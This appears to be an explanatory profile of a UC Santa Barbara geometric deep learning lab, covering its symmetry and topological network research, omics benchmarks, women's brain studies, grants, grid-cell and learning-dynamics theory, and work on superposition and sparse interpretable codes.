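The 2026 paper by Mathe and colleagues turns these results into a software library for seven combinations of group and domain. For 128 shifts, the library computes 128 coefficients instead of 8,256, in 0.14 milliseconds instead of 8.81 on a high-end graphics processor. The new pooling beat max pooling by 5 percentage points in a test on 3D scans of organs, but only equalled the alternatives on images of tissue samples. On digits drawn on a sphere and then rotated, its accuracy was 95.8 percent, within 0.3 points of a network that took 364 times as long. The developers have not proved completeness for the sphere, but they successfully reconstructed every signal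 they tried.

The Geometric Intelligence Lab advertises the library as "consistently" better than the alternatives when data are scarce. The abstract describes the method only as "competitive" across 46 comparisons, which fits the results better.

### Networks for relations, and a negative result

Besides rotations, a designer can build the pattern of relations between a system's parts into a network. A graph neural network represents the parts as nodes and their relations as edges, and repeatedly updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours. An edge joins only two nodes, but some relations involve more, as when three proteins work only as a complex. Topological deep learning adds triangles, faces and other larger units to the graph and passes information between them as well.

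Since 2021 the NSF has funded Miolane's work on topological deep learning, which models relations among groups of nodes as well as pairs. In April 2023 Mathilde Papillon, Sanborn, Mustafa Hajij of Santa Clara University and Miolane published a survey of the field. A large group of developers then built TopoX, a set of Python packages for constructing topological domains and training networks on them. TopoBench provides common data sets and procedures for comparing the networks. The methods require a lot of computation because the number of possible triples and larger groups rises steeply with the number of nodes. HOPSE, a later method from the lab, avoids passing messages between these groups and, according to the lab, runs up to seven times faster.

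OgBench (Cornelis, Mathe and colleagues, 2026), also titled *OmicsGBench*, tests whether this kind of structure helps with omics data, measurements of thousands of genes, transcripts or proteins at once. Most benchmarks for graph networks contain many small graphs, but omics studies have few patients and one very large graph. OgBench adapts the design of TopoBench and lets researchers change one component, such as the choice of genes or the rule for drawing edges between them, while keeping the patients, preprocessing and training the same.

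Widely used graph networks often did no better than simple neural networks without a graph, or than classical statistical methods. This result is awkward for a laboratory that builds networks around structure, and the lab deserves credit for publishing it. A plausible reason the graph fails to help where rotation symmetry does is that researchers have to choose the edges between genes themselves, while a rotated cell really is the same cell. With few patients, the network has little chance to learn which edges to ignore. Cornelis and colleagues conclude that the field should reconsider how it uses graphs for biological data.

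### Women's brains and the digital twin

The same problem of few subjects and many measurements affects the lab's medical work, much of which concerns women's brains. Miolane argues that neuroscientists have neglected this subject. In a talk for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, she said that fewer than 0.5 percent of brain-imaging articles from the previous 25 years considered health factors specific to women.

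The same organisation gave $1 million in 2024 for "An AI Digital Twin of the Maternal Brain". A digital twin is a computer model fitted to data from a real system and used to simulate it. Miolane writes that her twins combine brain images with cognitive and molecular data to forecast brain health, detect disease early and support personalised care. These are aims so far. To be useful, a twin would have to predict a woman's later scans from her earlier ones better than an average over other women would. Her CV gives no accuracy for any such forecast, so it is too early to treat the twin as a medical tool.

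According to the Geometric Intelligence Lab, the 2026 study *The progression of sex differences in brain networks across the lifespan* found that boys and girls start with very similar brains, but their networks diverge at the onset of puberty and remain different well into adulthood. This holds for both structural networks, the physical connections between regions, and functional networks, the regions that are active together. The timing is consistent with sex hormones being the cause, but the social lives of boys and girls also change at that age. A difference between group averages also does not show how much individual boys and girls overlap.

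Louisa Cornelis, a doctoral student and the first author of the OgBench paper, also studies frontotemporal degeneration, a form of dementia. She uses graph networks on protein measurements to predict patients' cognitive decline and to find the molecules that drive it, and she uses language models to help analyse the literature. OgBench is a reason to check any such prediction against a simple method first.

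### People

Miolane's September 2025 CV describes a team of 14 researchers. Much of the symmetry work came from Adele Myers Lantow, who also studies how to measure distances between shapes, and from Simon Mataigne, whom Miolane co-supervises with Pierre-Antoine Absil of UCLouvain in Belgium. Johan Mathe, her former colleague at Atmo, advises the lab. Papillon works on topological deep learning and models of body movement, and won a best-paper award for a system that generates dance.

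Francisco Acosta studies the geometry of neural activity, Bariscan Kurtkaya studies memory, and Abby Bertics, a former AI reporter at *The Economist*, studies navigation. Among the postdoctoral researchers, Guillermo Bernárdez Gil works on topological deep learning, Sarah Kushner on computational geometry, and Fatih Dinc on AI and neuroscience. Dinc won the 2026 Richard C. DiPrima Prize from the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics for his dissertation.

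The lab's members page lists the later posts of three former postdoctoral researchers. Sanborn became head of theory at the company Science, Bongjin Koo became a researcher at the New York Structural Biology Center, and David Klindt joined the faculty of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Klindt also led the paper on superposition that he wrote with Miolane.

### Posts, grants and honours

Miolane founded REAL AI for Science with her UC Santa Barbara colleagues Haewon Jeong and Yao Qin. They observe that AI usually improves with more data, which is too expensive to collect in many sciences. They hope to reduce the need for data by combining Jeong's work on generative models, Miolane's on geometry and Qin's on models that handle several types of data.

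She also helps run the AI Core of the Ann S. Bowers Women's Brain Health Initiative. Her CV lists her as director of both REAL AI and the AI Core, but the lab's website lists her as co-director of both, and the Bowers initiative's website also lists her as co-director of the AI Core. "Co-director" seems the safer title for REAL AI too, since it has three founders.

Her CV lists these grants and gifts, with her share where the money was divided:

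| Year | Source | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | NIH | Membrane proteins | $600,000 |
| 2021 | NSF | Topological deep learning | $400,000 |
| 2022 | Noyce Initiative | Women's health | $325,000 |
| 2023 | NSF | Symmetries in computer vision | $500,000 |
| 2023 | NSF CAREER | Shape learning | $496,000 |
| 2024 | Noyce Foundation | Women's brain health | $600,000 |
| 2024 | Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | Maternal-brain twin | $1,000,000 |
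| 2025 | Anonymous | REAL AI | $500,000 |

The total is about $4.4 million, of which $1.9 million is for women's health. The vision grant was worth $1.2 million in all. Sanborn and Christian Shewmake, a doctoral candidate at UC Berkeley, led the project. Miolane, Jeong, Qin and Sanjukta Krishnagopal have since won a shared $1 million NSF award, REAL AI's first federal grant. They will use it to develop AI for finding scientific laws in systems whose parts interact in groups of three or more. Such systems are also the subject of topological deep learning.

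Apart from the CAREER award, her honours since 2021 include a UC Regents' Junior Faculty award (2022), which supported large-scale reliability tests of Geomstats, and a Hellman Fellowship (2024). In 2025 she became a Public Voices Fellow of the OpEd Project, which aims to widen the range of people who shape public debate. In November 2026 the university still listed her as an assistant professor, with courtesy appointments in mathematics and computer science.

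## Theories of neural networks and public views on AI, 2022 to 2026

On 20 April 2026, Miolane spoke with Claire Isabel Webb, a historian of science, in *The Geometry of Consciousness* at the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes long-term thinking (Webb and Miolane, 2026). Miolane claimed that brains and artificial neural networks reach the same solution when they keep track of position. She compared neuroscience today with astronomy after Kepler, who found that planets move in ellipses but did not explain why. Newton's laws later explained this, and her lab is looking for equations that would do the same for intelligent systems, whatever they are made of.

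### Position on a torus

Her main example is the grid cell, a neuron that fires whenever an animal crosses one of a set of regularly spaced places. Suppose one cell's firing places are 50 cm apart in a square pattern. An animal 120 cm east and 35 cm north of a corner has gone 2.4 spacings east and 0.7 north. The pattern repeats every spacing, so only the fractions, (0.4, 0.7), affect the cell's firing. Each fraction, or phase, runs from 0 to 1 and starts again, so it is a position on a circle. A pair of phases gives a position on each of two circles, which together specify a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

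Other cells in the same group have the same pattern shifted sideways, so the two phases determine how all of them fire. Their joint activity stays on a two-dimensional torus, no matter how many of them one records. (Real grids are hexagonal, so the repeating tile is a rhombus, but joining its opposite edges also gives a torus.) The torus is a quotient space like those in Miolane's thesis, in which positions that differ by whole spacings count as one point. Positions at 120, 70 and 20 cm therefore fall on the same point of this torus. A second group of cells with a spacing of 70 cm would distinguish them, because its phases there would be 0.71, 0 and 0.29.

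The web page for the talk credits Miolane's lab with finding the torus in neurons, but in the talk she credited other researchers, who had recorded 150 neurons in a mouse. The best-known recordings are from rats, published by Edvard and May-Britt Moser's team in *Nature* in 2022. According to the Simons Foundation (2022), the team recorded the rats as they moved freely in an open space, using Neuropixels probes, electrodes dense enough to record hundreds of grid cells at once. The theorist Ila Fiete had predicted that seeing the full pattern would take 40 to 60 cells, far more than older probes could usually record.

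Miolane's lab studies artificial neural networks, where, as she said, others also did the earlier work. A recurrent neural network, which carries its internal state from one step to the next, receives a simulated animal's velocity and learns to update its estimate of the animal's position, a process called path integration. After training, the activity of the network's units also traces a torus, and it does so again when training restarts from new random weights.

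### Rewards and a second agent

In *Global Distortions from Local Rewards*, Acosta, Dinc and colleagues (2024) trained path-integrating networks to take account of rewards at particular locations. The torus stretched and bent, changing its geometry but not its topology. The distortion affected firing patterns everywhere, although the rewards had changed only locally.

In the talk, Miolane described a more local effect, in which the network devotes more neurons to the rewarded place and represents it in finer detail. Rats show signs of both effects. According to Nautilus' *Goals and Rewards Redraw the Brain's Map of the World*, grid cells fired more often near a reward, and the neuroscientist Lisa Giocomo concluded that the rats' brains were producing a completely different map of the same space.

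Adding a second agent has a larger effect. In *Not so griddy*, Redman, Acosta and colleagues (2024) trained networks to track two agents in one environment. Grid responses became weaker, responses to the borders of the space became stronger, and some units responded to the position of one agent relative to the other. The topology of the joint activity also changed. Miolane said in the talk that the torus "quite explodes" in this case, and that her lab does not yet have an equation for it. The common solution is therefore known only for tracking a single agent.

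Networks trained on the same task can also solve it in different ways. Kurtkaya, Dinc, Miolane and others studied short-term memory in 35,000 recurrent networks and found two mechanisms, according to UC Santa Barbara. In one, activity changes slowly enough to preserve the memory, and in the other it repeats in a cycle.

### The design choices behind the grids

In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Fiete objected that grid cells appear in trained networks only under particular design choices, though they did not dispute the torus in brains. If researchers who know that brains have grid cells adjust a network until it has them too, the match is weak evidence that the network and the brain arrived at the same solution independently.

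The early results partly support this objection. A review of the field, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), describes a network by Cueva and Wei whose grids were often square instead of hexagonal. Its units could have negative activity, and its output was x and y coordinates rather than the activity of simulated place cells (neurons that each fire at one location). Whittington and colleagues got hexagonal grids, but they had built the network with its units already divided into groups. In a third model, the supposed grid cells may have been no more grid-like than smoothed noise.

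Even so, the review treats the trained networks as strong support for the idea that an efficient code for path integration is enough to produce grid cells. Frey, Mathis and Mathis (2023) discuss another reply, a theory of which circuit constraints are necessary for grid-like units to emerge. If the brain is subject to the same constraints, they become part of the explanation. For example, a neuron cannot have a negative firing rate, so requiring non-negative activity is easier to justify than choosing a particular output code because it produces grids.

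Miolane answers that the torus appears across random starting weights and network architectures. Changing the starting weights does not address the objection, and changing the architecture addresses it only in part if researchers keep the same output code. The same shape also does not imply the same algorithm. Hand-built models of the brain circuit rely on conjunctive grid cells, which respond to both direction and position, and according to the review, no trained network has been shown to path-integrate that way.

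Miolane explains the periodic firing by efficiency. She says that both brains and networks represent space as a sum of waves, as a Fourier transform does, and that a few strong waves give a good approximation. In April 2026 the lab was about to publish this work. She said the theory also predicts which shapes neuroscientists should find in other systems, such as the visual cortex, but that those predictions still needed testing.

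### Which features a network learns first

The lab has firmer results on why waves appear in networks that learn arithmetic. When training starts from very small weights, the error often drops suddenly between long plateaus. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that explains this pattern in two-layer networks. Miolane shared the main responsibility for the framework with Daniel Kunin, Giovanni Luca Marchetti and James Simon.

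At first every neuron is dormant, with weights so small that it hardly affects the output. Training changes the direction of a dormant neuron's weights much faster than their size. The direction moves towards higher utility, which is

U = average over the data of (the neuron's output × the remaining error),

where the remaining error is the target minus the network's current output. The first neuron to grow large enough becomes active, and the active neurons then quickly adjust together to reduce the error. What they cannot explain becomes the new remaining error, and the dormant neurons compete again.

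One test was addition on a clock with 20 hours, where 15 + 8 = 3. A fixed list of 20 values represents zero, and the same list shifted by *n* places represents the number *n*. Kunin and colleagues built the list from three waves with Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. In the theory, the error at each plateau is the sum of the squared coefficients not yet learned, divided by 20, so it starts at 6.56 and falls to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero, as the network learns the waves from strongest to weakest. The minimum waiting time depends on the inverse cube of the coefficient, so other things being equal, a wave half as strong takes eight times as long to appear. Six neurons are enough for each wave, and the trained network divided its 18 neurons by frequency, as predicted.

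Kunin and colleagues proved that their procedure matches actual training for diagonal linear networks, a simple type of network, in the limit as the starting weights approach zero. A general proof is still missing. For clock addition, they assumed that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once to simplify the problem. The framework covers only two-layer networks, and the authors note that in practice the error does not always fall in visible steps.

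### Why depth saves width

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extended this analysis from adding two numbers to combining k elements of any finite group. For example, the elements can be turns and flips of a triangle, where the order matters. The network receives a sequence of such moves and has to output the single move that has the same effect.

For groups like this one, the Fourier transform uses small matrices as well as ordinary waves. Marchetti and colleagues proved that a two-layer network learns these components one at a time. When the components are real, as they are for the triangle, it learns them in descending order of

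sᵏ⁺¹ / n^((k−1)/2),

where s is the component's strength in the input code and n is the size of its matrix. If each move has its own input slot, all the strengths are 1. The one-dimensional component, which records whether the triangle has ended up flipped, then scores 1. The two-dimensional component, which holds the rest, scores 0.71 for sequences of two moves and only 0.06 for sequences of nine. Earlier researchers had suspected that small components come first but had difficulty detecting it, and the formula suggests why, since they studied pairs.

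A two-layer network becomes impractical for long sequences because it has to obtain a product from sums. For two numbers, this takes two squared terms:

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4.

Each additional factor doubles the number of plus-and-minus combinations. For addition on a clock with ten hours, the construction needs 30 neurons to combine two numbers and 28,160 to combine ten. Marchetti and colleagues proved that exponential growth is unavoidable in general. The results of 2,205 training runs were consistent with the predicted width.

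A deeper network can combine the elements in pairs. Because (ab)c = a(bc), a recurrent network can multiply the first two, then multiply the result by the third, and so on. Its width does not depend on the length of the sequence. A network with many layers can combine separate pairs at the same time, so 16 elements become eight, four, two and one in four rounds.

These are theoretical designs whose weights Marchetti and colleagues chose by hand. They did not prove that training finds such solutions, although recurrent networks they trained on one family of groups developed part of the expected structure. The theory also assumes a finite group, a special input code and a polynomial response from each neuron, so it is still far from describing language models.

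### Unmixing the features

Researchers know in advance which features to look for in clock addition, but not in a large network trained on photographs or text, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, combines existing results into a three-step account of how to recover the features. A preprint, *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), sets out the argument in detail.

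The first step is a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a network perfectly trained to classify objects recovers the underlying features up to a linear mixing. Each neuron's activity is then a weighted sum of those features. In the preprint's example, adding an image network's responses to a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball gives approximately its response to a picture of both.

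The second step, sparse coding, undoes the mixing by finding the explanation with the fewest active features. Suppose feature A produces activity (1, 0) in two neurons, B produces (0, 1) and C produces (1, 1). Activity of (3, 3) could come from A and B together or from C alone, and sparse coding selects C. According to the theory of compressed sensing, this works with high probability if the number of neurons is at least of the order k log(n/k), where k is the number of active features out of n possible ones. For a million features with 100 active at a time, that is about 920 neurons, times a constant. Doubling the number of possible features raises the 920 only to about 990.

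The third step checks whether people can interpret the result. In a word intrusion test, people see the words that most strongly activate a feature, plus one that does not belong, such as "one, two, three, elephant", and try to pick out the intruder. The preprint cites an experiment by Murphy and colleagues in which precision on such a test rose from 46 percent with ordinary word codes to 92 percent with sparse ones. The answer can depend on context. In "apple, orange, android", the intruder is "android" if the subject is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems.

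The first two steps don't yet fit together. The theorem in the first step assumes as many neurons as features, but superposition means there are fewer neurons than features, a gap that Klindt and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint. The second step also assumes that researchers know how the features are mixed, but in practice they have to learn this "dictionary" from the network's activity. They usually use sparse autoencoders, small networks that are fast but do not recover the features optimally. A May 2026 workshop paper listed on Vitória Barin-Pacela's page at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, reports that the dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders point in substantially wrong directions. With a good dictionary, the problem was solvable at every scale tested, so the theory still holds, but sparse autoencoders do not yet learn dictionaries good enough to apply it.

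Another objection is that some features are curved surfaces rather than single directions, as in Miolane's own example of the torus. Grid cell activity has no single direction for position, so a dictionary of directions would have to cover the torus in patches. The preprint concedes that object orientation poses the same problem and suggests that extensions of compressed sensing could handle it. It also notes that sums do not record which features belong together, since "blue triangle and red square" has the same sum as "red triangle and blue square".

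### Experts to steer AI

In *The fifth era of science*, published in *PLOS Biology* on 10 June 2025, Miolane argues that science has passed through empirical, theoretical, computational and data-driven eras and is entering one in which AI systems form and test hypotheses themselves. She accepts that AI might lead in parts of chemistry and materials science, where data are plentiful and experiments give clear feedback. Elsewhere, she compares it to a tireless, overenthusiastic intern who needs guidance from experts.

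Her main example is biomedical imaging. In the version republished by Long Now, she cites a leading medical database with 59,000 images and a collection of about 32,000 three-dimensional cell images, roughly a thousand times fewer than AI needs. In cryo-electron microscopy, the details that matter can be 100 times weaker than the noise. Scientists had to curate 529 data sets to make one AI system for cleaning up such images possible.

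The comparison with an intern no longer fits AI in at least one field, mathematics, where AI has since solved problems that had been open for decades. The essay does not discuss mathematics, but the field meets her conditions for autonomous AI because a computer can check a proof quickly and cheaply. Her conditions have therefore held up better than the comparison. We cannot infer from AI's success with proofs how well it would analyze a few thousand noisy scans on its own.

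She also called for training researchers in AI and AI experts in the sciences. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that only 27 percent of researchers worldwide think they have adequate training in AI tools.

### Consciousness, scale and trust

At Long Now, Miolane distinguished intelligence from consciousness. She defined intelligence as the capacity to perceive an environment and take actions that maximise the chance of success at a task, which does not require conscious experience. She thinks geometry may still help in the study of consciousness, and cited other researchers' recordings of head-direction cells, which track where an animal's head is pointing. The joint activity of these cells forms a ring. The ring persisted in REM sleep, when dreams are most vivid, but became a less orderly, cone-like shape in non-REM sleep. She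 called this a hint, which seems right, since much else in the brain changes between the two kinds of sleep. When asked whether an AI could feel regret or love, she said she did not know.

An audience member asked why AI needs giant data centres when the brain runs on about as much power as a light bulb. Miolane answered that very large networks find geometric structure by themselves, while small ones do less well unless a designer builds that structure in. Her lab's results support this for rotations in small image networks but not for graphs of genes, so built-in structure can substitute for some network size only when it is the right structure.

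Miolane also believes research software should be a public good, and her lab's main packages are open source. In her view, AI that people do not understand is hard to control and trust. The superposition preprint similarly argues that transparency becomes more urgent as language models enter healthcare, finance and security. Neither the Long Now talk nor the *PLOS Biology* essay discusses catastrophic risk, regulation or a pause in AI development.
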